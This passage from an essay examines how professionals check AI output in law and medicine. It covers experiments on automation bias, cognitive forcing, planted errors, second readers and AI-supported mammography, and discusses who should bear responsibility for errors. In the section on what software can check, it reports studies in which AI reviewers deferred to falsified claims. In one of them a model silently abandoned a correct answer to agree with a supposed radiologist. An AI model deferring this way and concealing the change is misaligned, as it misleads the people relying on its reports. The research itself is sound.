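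Accountability seems to have backfired in a newer experiment, reported in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?* Bernstein and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists decide which of 90 chest X-rays needed a follow-up scan. The radiologists saw results that supposedly came from an AI system, and 12 of these results were deliberately wrong. Before some sessions the researchers told the radiologists that the AI results would be kept on file, and before another that they would be deleted.

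When the AI raised a false alarm, the radiologists ordered an unnecessary scan in 86.0% of readings if they thought the results would stay on file and 80.5% if they thought the results would be deleted. Without AI, they ordered one in 51.4% of readings. The gap between 86.0% and 80.5% is small and comes from only six people, but an obvious explanation is that following the software is safer for a radiologist when there is a record, because she may have to defend overruling it if it turns out to be right.

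A lawyer has less reason to defer to the tool in this way. The judge normally sees only the brief, and nobody will blame the lawyer for deleting a citation the tool suggested.

Money may motivate people less than having someone look at their work. In Beck and colleagues' online experiment, a bonus for good performance had no consistent effect on how well people caught wrong AI figures. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), a March 2026 paper found that service workers neglected to check AI content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

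### When is a check worth its cost?

A simple model helps to show what penalties can do. A person who weighs only costs and benefits will check an output when

*chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss avoided > cost of the check*

Suppose, for illustration, that a thorough check of a brief takes $600 of a lawyer's time, that 10% of briefs contain a serious error, and that the check catches 90% of those errors. An error that gets through has a 50% chance of being discovered, and the penalty is $5,000. The expected penalty for an uncaught error is therefore $2,500, so the check saves the lawyer an average of 0.10 × 0.90 × $2,500 = $225. If she cares only about the penalty, she won't spend $600 on the check.

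An uncaught error also harms the client, the other side and the court. If the total loss to everyone is $20,000, the check is worth 0.10 × 0.90 × $20,000 = $1,800, three times its cost.

| Briefs with a serious error | Value of a $600 check to the lawyer | Value to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $675 | $5,400 |
| 10% | $225 | $1,800 |
| 3% | $67.50 | $540 |
| 1% | $22.50 | $180 |

With these numbers, the check is worthwhile for everyone combined when more than about 3.3% of briefs contain an error, but the lawyer herself gains financially only above about 27%. Between those rates, she has a financial reason to skip a check she ought to make.

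Higher penalties can make checking worth its cost. If 10% of briefs contain errors, the penalty would have to exceed about $13,300. Better detection of errors by courts would also help, but not enough on its own, because even a certain $5,000 penalty would make the check worth only $450, less than it costs.

Actual penalties are mostly lower than that. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. The median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000, and some of the amounts include the other side's legal fees. Only 116 of the 587 entries recorded a professional sanction.

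For many lawyers, though, the fine is probably the smallest part of the loss. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a judge found that the federal prosecutor Rudy Renfer had knowingly filed a brief with fabricated quotations, after failing to check what an AI tool had written. The judge limited the sanction to a public reprimand because of the professional consequences Renfer had already suffered. Lawyers also check because they care about their clients and take pride in their work, motives the model leaves out.

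The model also assumes the lawyer knows the chance of an error. Jacquelene Robinson, who drafted the State Farm motions, thought her tool had already checked the citations. A lawyer who puts the chance of an error at zero expects no benefit from checking, whatever the penalty. Telling such a lawyer the tool's real error rate could change her behavior more than doubling the fine would.

Better tools reduce the value of checking. If only 1% of briefs contain an error, a $600 check prevents $180 of harm on average, so a rule requiring it would waste $420 per brief. A penalty could still make lawyers check, but only if it exceeded $133,000. As tools improve, rules that require the same thorough check of every output will therefore become harder to justify for routine work.

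A cheaper check can still be worth doing. Suppose that looking up every case name costs $30 and catches half the errors. At a 1% error rate, the check prevents $100 of harm. At a 10% error rate, it is worth $125 to a lawyer who faces the $5,000 penalty, so she would look up the names but still not pay $600 to read the cases. Gary Sasso predicted roughly this when he objected to the Fifth Circuit's proposal.

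The stakes can matter as much as the error rate. If a wrong drug dose would cause $2 million of harm, a $600 check that catches 90% of errors is worth making even when only one recommendation in 3,000 is wrong.

### What clinical records show about checking

Hospitals have some data that courts lack, because their electronic records log what clinicians do with AI output. Many clinicians now use AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft a note that the clinician is supposed to review before signing.

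Time spent on notes is the easiest thing to measure. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden and Efficiency* (Duggan et al., 2025), 46 clinicians' time in notes fell from 10.3 to 8.2 minutes per appointment after they began using a scribe. Because this time includes typing, reading and correcting, the drop doesn't show how carefully they checked the drafts. A clinician could save two minutes by typing less, even while reading the draft carefully, or by barely reading it.

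*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac and colleagues, 2025), a randomized trial with 238 physicians, found that one scribe cut time spent on notes by about 10% compared with usual practice, while another made no clear difference. Physicians reported that the notes occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies, so they evidently read at least some of the drafts. Their reports can't include the errors they missed.

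Edits are some evidence of checking, since a clinician who changes a draft has presumably read part of it. But an edit may only fix the style, and an unedited draft may have been correct, so researchers need to know which drafts were wrong to interpret edits. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, planted errors in four of 18 AI-drafted replies to simulated patients and asked 20 primary care doctors to review them. The doctors missed about two thirds of the errors but sent only 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, so some doctors must have edited a faulty draft without correcting the error.

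In real use, clinicians often ignore AI-drafted replies to patient messages. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia and colleagues (2024) found that clinicians used the drafts for about 20% of replies on average. A clinician who ignores a draft may have spotted a problem with it or may just prefer to write her own.

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang et al., 2025) compared nearly 12,000 X-ray reports that radiologists wrote from AI drafts with the same number written without them. Reports took an average of 160 seconds with the drafts and 189 seconds without. In an independent review of 800 of the cases, other radiologists found no difference in clinical accuracy. Saving time apparently did not make the reports worse, but good drafts could produce the same result even if the radiologists had checked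 them less carefully.

Clinicians who rarely work without AI may get worse at noticing what it misses. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined this at four Polish centers that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel but still did some colonoscopies without it. In colonoscopies done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centers introduced it and 22.4% afterwards.

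That is a large drop for experienced doctors over a few months. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients, so those examined without AI in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors' workload had also grown, and tired doctors may miss more. The study also did not test how well the doctors caught the software's mistakes while using it.

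## What makes a human check catch more errors?

Duties and penalties are meant to make people check AI output more carefully. Researchers have also tried changing how the check is done, such as when the user sees the AI's answer, how long the check takes or which outputs get a second reader.

### Answering before seeing the AI's advice

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a tool so that people have to think about a problem before they can accept the tool's answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists serve a similar purpose.

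In the best-known test, Buçinca and colleagues (2021, *To Trust or to Think*) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave advice but picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to either answer first and then have a chance to revise, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

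| Condition | Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Chose the right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Advice shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing recovered almost half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice. It hardly changed overall accuracy, because people also followed correct advice a little less often. The three forcing designs worked about equally well. The more participants liked and trusted their version of the tool, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so a vendor that chooses a design by user satisfaction may choose a bad one.

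Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric violence-risk decisions, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse, and notes "alert fatigue" among physicians. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. Busy professionals may also get around these measures. For example, a doctor who has to enter a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can type the first thing that comes to mind.

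### Should the doctor or the AI go first?

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders by having 70 American doctors work through written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other wrote down their answers, pasted them into the tool along with the case, and then saw the AI's analysis. The tool could also show both groups where the doctor and the AI disagreed.

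Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they saw it second, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors using only conventional resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored about 90%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9 percentage points better. Those who saw it second improved these decisions in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

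These results don't show that answering first is a bad safeguard. The AI usually outperformed the doctors, so relying on it more would tend to raise their scores. The researchers didn't plant any errors, so the trial can't show which order helps doctors reject a wrong diagnosis. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies that has the same problem. The meta-analysis found that people did better when they considered AI output alongside their own assessment than when the person handed the case to the AI or the AI handed it to the person.

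A kidney-medicine trial gives some indirect support for having clinicians answer before they see the AI's suggestions. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026) reports that clinicians rarely changed a correct first answer to a wrong one after seeing those suggestions. Their top three diagnoses included the correct one in 57.5% of cases with AI and 37.2% without it.

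In the Everett trial, the AI's output also depended on whether it received the doctor's diagnoses first, even though its instructions called for an independent analysis. In a comparison of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received them and in 3% when it had not. A doctor could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

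The vendor could fix this by running the AI on the case alone and hiding its answer until the doctor has committed to their own. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) suggests a similar but untested approach for individual users, who would begin with a neutral prompt that doesn't mention the suspected diagnosis and record both judgments before comparing them.

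Doctors who followed the instructions took 723 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 seconds when the AI answered first. An extra minute and a half is reasonable for a difficult diagnosis. Answering first would add much more time in legal research, because the lawyer would have to do the research herself. She could instead write down the two or three authorities she expects to find, which takes a minute and might help her notice if one is missing from the AI's answer. This approach still needs testing.

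### Making the check cheaper

People are more likely to check an answer if checking takes much less effort than working it out themselves. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce how often people accepted wrong answers on easy mazes, but they did on harder ones, because checking the explanation was much easier than solving the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations were easier to understand and when right answers earned them more money.

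Many explanations may fail to help a checker because they don't make the output easier to verify. A lawyer who gets two pages of reasoning with a deposition summary still has to reread the transcript. Linking each sentence of the summary to the matching lines of testimony makes it much quicker to confirm what the summary includes, but doesn't help the lawyer find what it leaves out.

For legal citations, a link to the exact paragraph is much better than a link to a 40-page opinion. If the exact link cut the time per case from ten minutes to two, a lawyer could check 18 cases in 36 minutes instead of three hours. But the lawyer also needs enough surrounding text to see whose view the paragraph states. A highlighted sentence may come from a dissent, or from the court's summary of an argument it later rejected. Even with short, highlighted passages, the physicians who tested CORA often thought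 the text supported a claim when it didn't.

### Why a citation alone may not help

A citation helps users find errors only if they open the source, and they rarely do. In a user study of several AI chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but people hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction stayed high even for systems with less accurate references.

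Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how sources and explanations affect trust. They gave 308 American adults hard factual questions with two possible answers, along with an AI's answer to each question.

| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
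| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources alone helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Explanations made people more likely to accept both, and adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the sources' benefit in rejecting wrong answers. Explanations of wrong answers did help when they contradicted themselves, with 30.3% of people answering correctly, compared with 16.7% when the explanations were consistent.

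Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, and they spent about twice as long on each question. Several participants said an answer was more credible simply because it had sources, so a citation can increase readers' trust in an answer even if they never check the source.

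Vendors could show the evidence next to the claim instead of behind a link. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which people engaged more with sources when the evidence appeared within the page, for example in a dropdown. Law firms and hospitals can choose products that do this, but an individual user usually has to accept the vendor's design.

### Planting known errors

A deployer can measure how many errors its staff catch by planting some in the AI output. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. The software then shows the screener that the threat was fake and records whether she spotted it.

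Rare errors are easier to miss than common ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects in pictures resembling luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Specialists at work also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read just those 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12%. As AI tools improve and errors become rarer, users may therefore miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

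Planting errors could counteract this by making errors more common. If 1% of a firm's AI drafts contained a serious error, planting one in another 2% would triple the number its lawyers encountered. It is uncertain whether this would keep lawyers alert, because reading a brief is very different from searching an image.

If a lawyer misses 5 of 20 planted errors, her true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. If a firm misses 50 of 200, the range narrows to about 19% to 32%, which is precise enough to compare two tools but of little use for judging any one lawyer.

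The system must also remove every planted error before the document leaves the organization. A law firm could program its software to reveal the fake citation as soon as the lawyer approves the draft, and to block filing until the citation is removed. A hospital should use fictional patients or old cases, so that nobody receives treatment because of a fake finding.

### Auditing a sample of approved work

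In a sampling audit, a second person thoroughly rechecks a random selection of outputs that users have already approved. This finds real errors, including kinds that nobody thought to plant, but it is an inefficient way to measure rare ones. If 1% of approved briefs contain a serious error, an audit of 100 briefs has about a 37% chance of finding none.

Announcing an audit may also encourage better checking, because users know they may have to explain any output to an expert. Auditing 5% of briefs for two hours each would add an average of six minutes per brief.

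### A second reader

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. This roughly doubles the work, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries have too few radiologists to sustain it.

In cancer screening, two readers tend to miss the same difficult cases, which limits how many errors the second reader catches. If each reader missed 25% of cancers and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss only about 6%. But *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German figures showing that screening with double reading detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers, though some of the others were probably invisible at the time.

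A second reader helps less if both readers start from the same AI output. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated cockpit. Crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated directions and to miss problems the automation had not flagged. A law firm would therefore probably gain more from a second lawyer who sees the legal question before the AI draft than from one who only rereads the draft.

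AI can also serve as an independent reader. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, radiologists did not see the AI's results, so the AI could not influence where they looked. It could still catch what they missed, because a high AI risk score sent a mammogram to a group discussion even if no radiologist had flagged it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found slightly more cancers than two radiologists.

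### Training with real mistakes

Twenty hours of AI literacy training did not stop physicians in Pakistan from following wrong recommendations. The content of the training may matter more than its length. In the crew experiment, training that focused on automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants run a simulated process-control system. Some experienced the automation's failures during training, while others only heard about them. Those who had experienced failures later did more to verify the automation's diagnoses, though still not always enough. The study was small, but a hospital could easily apply its lesson by giving clinicians 20 practice cases that include a tool's actual mistakes before introducing the tool. The hospital would need new cases whenever an update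 changed the kinds of mistakes the tool made.

### What software can check

Software can look up every cited case at little cost, and nobody has to remember to start the check. A person still has to look up the citations that fail it.

Deciding whether a case supports a claim is harder, and the best tools for it are themselves language models. Suppose a set of briefs contained 4,000 citations and 200 errors, and GPT-5 did as well on them as it did in Liu and colleagues' test with planted citation errors. It would find about 169 of the errors, but more than half of its flags would be false alarms, so it would flag at least 338 passages. A lawyer who read only those passages would save a great deal of time but miss about 31 errors, so the lawyer would still need to check at least a sample of the unflagged passages.

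A second AI model can also rely too much on the first. *Trusting the Tool* tested this in 16,572 reviews of computer code for security flaws, using 11 model configurations from four vendors. The researchers gave each model notes from a code-analysis program, some of which they had falsified.

False assurances that a safety check existed reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False claims that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the reviewing models tended to look for the check and find it. The models were therefore misled most by assurances, which were the claims that most needed checking. A comparable assurance in a legal brief would be "no later decision has overruled this case".

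Telling the models to be skeptical did not reliably help. The most promising instruction, to treat assurances as claims to verify, did not help on new examples. Verifying each note in a separate request, then showing the model which notes were false, worked better. This raised accuracy when the assurances were false by 12 points for one model and about half as much for another, though the second gain could have been due to chance.

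*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) suggests that the apparent source of a false claim matters too. Four Claude models answered questions about medical images and then received a false finding. The most advanced, Claude Opus 5, abandoned its right answer in 10 of 13 cases when the finding supposedly came from a radiologist, but in only 1 of 13 when it supposedly came from a software tool. The pilot used only 20 images, and the two versions also differed in how the finding reached the model, so the radiologist's authority may not explain the whole gap.

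The models almost never mentioned that the false finding contradicted their first answer. In one case, Opus 5 first described the curve of the diaphragm as normal. After reading the supposed radiologist's opinion, it reported that the curve was gone and cited the same image as evidence. A person who read only the final explanation could not tell that the model had changed its answer.

These experiments involve code and medical images, but they suggest how to use a second model to check a legal brief. The second model should get one claim at a time, in a new conversation, with the full text of the cited source. The prompt should leave out the first model's reasoning and any mention that a partner has approved the draft. If several models are asked to agree, the pressure to reach consensus can suppress a correct minority view, as Bokov and colleagues point out. A lawyer would learn more from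 seeing where the models disagree.

### Choosing which cases people read

The strongest evidence for redesigning human review comes from MASAI, a large Swedish trial that compared AI-supported mammogram reading with standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. Lund University, which helped fund the trial, says the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

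*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the AI group's mammograms went to a single reader. For every 10,000 mammograms, that means roughly 11,000 readings instead of 20,000.

In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported how well each kind of reading had worked (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

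| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance. The researchers set out to show that AI support would not increase these cancers by more than 20%, and the results rule out an increase of more than about 18%. The rise in the share of cancers found is less likely to be due to chance.

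MASAI shows that less human checking can produce better results if second readers check the scans where they are most useful. The trial can't separate the effect of this sorting from the effect of the marks on the images. With sorting, cancers that the AI scores low also get less attention. In a separate study of an AI model with the same kind of scale, only about 45% of cancers that appeared between screenings had received the top score. In the same study, a newer version of the model gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. An update can therefore change which women get two readers, so a hospital needs to know about it in advance.

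AI can also identify people who may need extra tests even though their mammograms looked normal. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a trial in women with negative mammograms whom AI rated as high risk. Those who had an additional MRI scan had less than a fifth of the rate of "early detection failure" seen in those who did not. Rereading the mammograms more carefully could not have achieved this if the cancers were not visible on them. Euronews' *Can AI help detect breast cancer faster?* (2026) reports that a new British trial will test whether AI helps radiologists detect breast cancer.

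In a study of 227 radiologists described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, an AI model read chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of them, yet AI assistance did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its predictions too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues conclude in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that unless radiologists can correct mistakes like this, it is best to give cases to either a human or AI alone, and only rarely to a human with AI help.

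If AI sorted screening mammograms and radiologists read only those it flagged, they would have more time for the cases where they add most, but nobody would catch the AI's confident mistakes in the rest. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian analysis of past examinations, which estimated that AI sorting could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. A hospital would need to decide whether the time saved could prevent more harm elsewhere than the missed cancers would cause.

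Law firms can't yet copy MASAI directly. Researchers could test its AI risk scores against later cancer diagnoses, but there is no comparable record of which AI-written legal claims turned out to be wrong. A firm can still sort cases by how much an error would matter. For example, two lawyers could read the three cases an argument depends on, and one lawyer could read the rest.

### What one person can do alone

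| Measure | What a lone user can do | What the deployer or vendor has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first | Write down an answer, or the expected authorities, before opening the AI's | The vendor runs the AI separately and hides its answer until the user commits |
| Cheaper checks | Ask for the exact passage and find it in the original | The vendor shows the passage in context; the deployer chooses a tool that does |
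| Planted errors | Practice on old work with known mistakes | The deployer plants errors, records misses and removes every one |
| Audits | Recheck a few finished matters | The deployer pays someone else to check a random sample |
| Second reader | Ask a colleague about the most important claims | The deployer provides time and keeps the readers independent |
| Citation software | Run a citation checker and look up whatever it flags | The vendor runs it automatically and shows a result for each citation |
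| AI reviewer | Test one claim against its source in a new conversation | The vendor builds separate verification into the product |
| Sorting by risk | Spend the most time on claims that could change the outcome | The vendor tests its risk scores; the deployer assigns readers |

A solo lawyer can do something in every row, but she must remember to do most of it when she is short of time. If she is rushed enough to consider not reading a case, she will also be tempted to skip writing down her own answer first. A vendor can build that step into the software, and a firm can refuse to file a brief until a second lawyer has approved it. EU law will require manufacturers of medical AI to design for human oversight, but doesn't prescribe any of these measures.

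## Who should carry which part of the duty?

Law firms, hospitals and vendors control many of the measures that help people catch AI errors, yet most rules and contracts leave the checking to the professional user. People disagree about whether professionals should carry this duty. Few people in the debate are neutral, because the answer also determines who pays when a check fails.

### The case for the professional user

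Only the professional using the tool knows the client or patient. For example, a patient may tell her doctor at the end of an appointment that she stopped taking a drug that is still on her record. The vendor could not learn that even by testing its tool on a million records.

Judges and patients can't check everything themselves, so they rely on professionals. A judge can partly trust a lawyer's account of a precedent because the lawyer could lose their license for misstating it. If lawyers could blame their software, judges would have to read every cited case. A professional also owes loyalty to the client, which a vendor does not. A doctor who must answer for a decision has a reason to reject a recommendation that suits the hospital's budget better than the patient.

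A single responsible person is also easy to find. Suppose a hospital buys a tool from one company, and the tool runs on a second company's model and reads records stored in a third company's system. An injured patient may not know that any of these companies exist, but can find the doctor's name on the chart.

Spreading responsibility may also make people less careful. Liu and Wu (2026) tested this with 96 licensed physicians in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then revise their answers. The researchers randomly varied what they told the physicians about who was responsible.

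| What the physicians were told | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Physician and AI share responsibility equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Responsibility depends on the situation, with reminders when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Telling physicians that responsibility was shared equally made their confidence a much worse guide to whether they were right. It may also have made them less accurate, although the difference from the first group could be due to chance. This supports the worry about spreading blame. But physicians told they were fully responsible did no better than those told nothing, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that putting the whole duty on users makes them careful.

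The reminders did best, though each group had only 24 people and nobody faced a real lawsuit. They also can't help when the physician and the AI make the same mistake, because physicians who agreed with the AI went straight to the next case.

### The case for vendors and deployers

Some faults are too rare for any one user to recognize. Suppose a tool gets the dose wrong for patients with kidney disease in one of every 2,000 recommendations. A doctor who sees 500 recommendations a year will see the fault about once every four years, and may take it for a fluke. A hospital with 400,000 recommendations a year will have about 200 cases, and a vendor with ten million will have about 5,000. The vendor can also fix the fault for everybody, whereas a doctor who catches it protects one patient.

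Discrimination is an even clearer example. A federal rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, according to the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, which opposed the rule when it was proposed. A doctor could conscientiously follow that rule and still miss that a tool underestimates pain in one ethnic group, because the pattern shows up only when someone compares thousands of patients.

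Deployers control things that neither the vendor nor the user can easily see. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports the AMA's example of software that makes a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician may have no way to check which data the software used. The hospital runs the records system, so it can test whether new results reach the tool. Bettelheim also describes triage software that could misjudge how ill someone is without the attending doctor's knowledge, in which case the doctor could not check the decision.

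Researchers at Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas at Austin warn in a policy brief, described by Healthcare in Europe, that physicians are unrealistically expected to know when to trust AI and when to override it. They think this could increase burnout and even errors. The experiments on automation bias support the claim that the expectation is unrealistic, since experienced doctors often fail to tell good advice from bad.

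Leaving the work to the vendor also has a weakness, because the vendor may not be required to do it. Gerke (2025) points out that current AI note-taking tools are not regulated as medical devices in the United States. The FDA therefore doesn't ensure that they are safe and effective, and clinicians, hospitals and manufacturers have to decide among themselves who does the work.

### The cheapest cost avoider

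The law professor Guido Calabresi proposed a way to settle such questions in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should keep down the total cost of accidents, of preventing them and of running the legal system. One way to do that is to put the loss on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and to skip the others.

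In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test by asking who is best placed to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, and then act on the result. This version fits AI tools better, because a user who could easily check the output may not realize that she needs to, as happened with Jacquelene Robinson in the State Farm case.

The vendor of a legal research tool is the cheapest cost avoider for a **fabricated source**. Suppose it spends $500,000 a year on software that looks up every citation, and its customers generate ten million citations a year. Each lookup then costs five cents. A lawyer who bills $300 an hour and takes two minutes to look up a case spends $10 of her time. She should still look up the citations that the software can't find, but if those are 3% of the total, her lookups cost an average of 30 cents across all citations.

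The answer changes for a general chatbot. Its maker may not have a complete case library and can't always tell whether a case name is meant for a brief or a novel. A law firm that lets its lawyers use the chatbot knows what they use it for, so it makes more sense for the firm to pay for a citation checker and run it on every draft.

When an AI tool misdescribes a source, the vendor and the lawyer should each help catch the error. The vendor can display the passage next to the claim and flag doubtful matches. The lawyer then has to decide whether the passage supports the argument in her brief, because current software is too unreliable to decide that for her. If the court opinion is behind a paywall that she can get past but the vendor can't, she also has to find the passage and compare it with the claim herself.

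Who should catch a **wrong inference** depends largely on whether the mistake would be the same for everyone. Any lawyer who asked Lexis+ AI the medical-leave question could have received the same wrong answer. The vendor knows which courts bind which, so it can correct that error for all its customers. A tool might also apply a guideline to a pregnant patient whom the guideline excludes. The vendor should catch that error if the pregnancy is in the record, but only the doctor can catch it if the patient has just told her doctor she is pregnant.

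Checking an AI tool's inferences often takes the user a lot of work, even when no one else is available to do it. Sánchez observes that a radiologist can easily inspect a marked area on a scan, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. If a tool often gets diagnoses wrong, a hospital could prevent more harm by not using it than by telling busy doctors to redo its reasoning.

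An **omission** is usually easiest for the vendor or deployer to prevent, since a user can find one only by redoing much of the task. A vendor can test its summaries on depositions whose key admissions are known. A hospital can compare scans the AI cleared with later cancer diagnoses and arrange for an independent reader. The exception is a fact that was never in the material given to the AI. If a client mentioned a second contract on the phone, only the lawyer can notice that the AI's summary leaves it out.

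Calabresi's test is less helpful when preventing an error takes precautions from several parties. If vendors had to pay for every false citation, lawyers would have less reason to read the cases. American courts often deal with this in injury cases by dividing the loss according to each party's share of the fault, but that brings back the expense of working out who did what. A vendor's standard terms may also undo the result by passing much of the loss back to the customer.

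### Does the human check mainly protect the vendor?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

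One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but the design of the system had also left them to take over suddenly, in confusing conditions, at a task they rarely performed.

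Whether a professional is in a moral crumple zone depends on how much she could have done to prevent the error. A clinician who acts on a false potassium reading, with no sign that anything is wrong, fits Elish's description well. A lawyer who files invented cases mostly doesn't, because she had the means and the time to find the error. Robinson falls in between, because both she and her firm could have prevented the mistake.

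Ben Green makes a related argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people generally can't provide the required oversight. The policies also do harm by making flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm because a person will make the final decision, and the agency and the vendor can both blame that person when something goes wrong.

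Green wrote about governments, but the American exemption for clinical decision support and the vendor terms that require human review rest on the same untested assumption that people will catch the errors.

In the CORA experiment, the physicians did worse overall than the tool would have done alone, so the experiment doesn't support the objection that removing the human check could be worse while tools still make mistakes. The objection is much stronger for legal citations, because looking up a case seldom leads a competent lawyer to reject a real one and can save a client's argument.

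Green doesn't propose removing people, however. He wants an agency first to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the plan before the agency adopts the tool. It is harder to decide what to do before that evidence exists, because waiting protects people from bad tools but also denies them good ones. Women in the Swedish MASAI trial benefited from AI-supported screening, and a rule that kept it out of clinics until every part of the oversight had passed its own test could have left more cancers undetected.

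Holding a tool back until someone has tested how well people catch its errors makes most sense when those errors are serious and the user is unlikely to notice them. For a tool that suggests search terms to a lawyer, the effort of such a test would outweigh the benefit.

### Who pays under American law?

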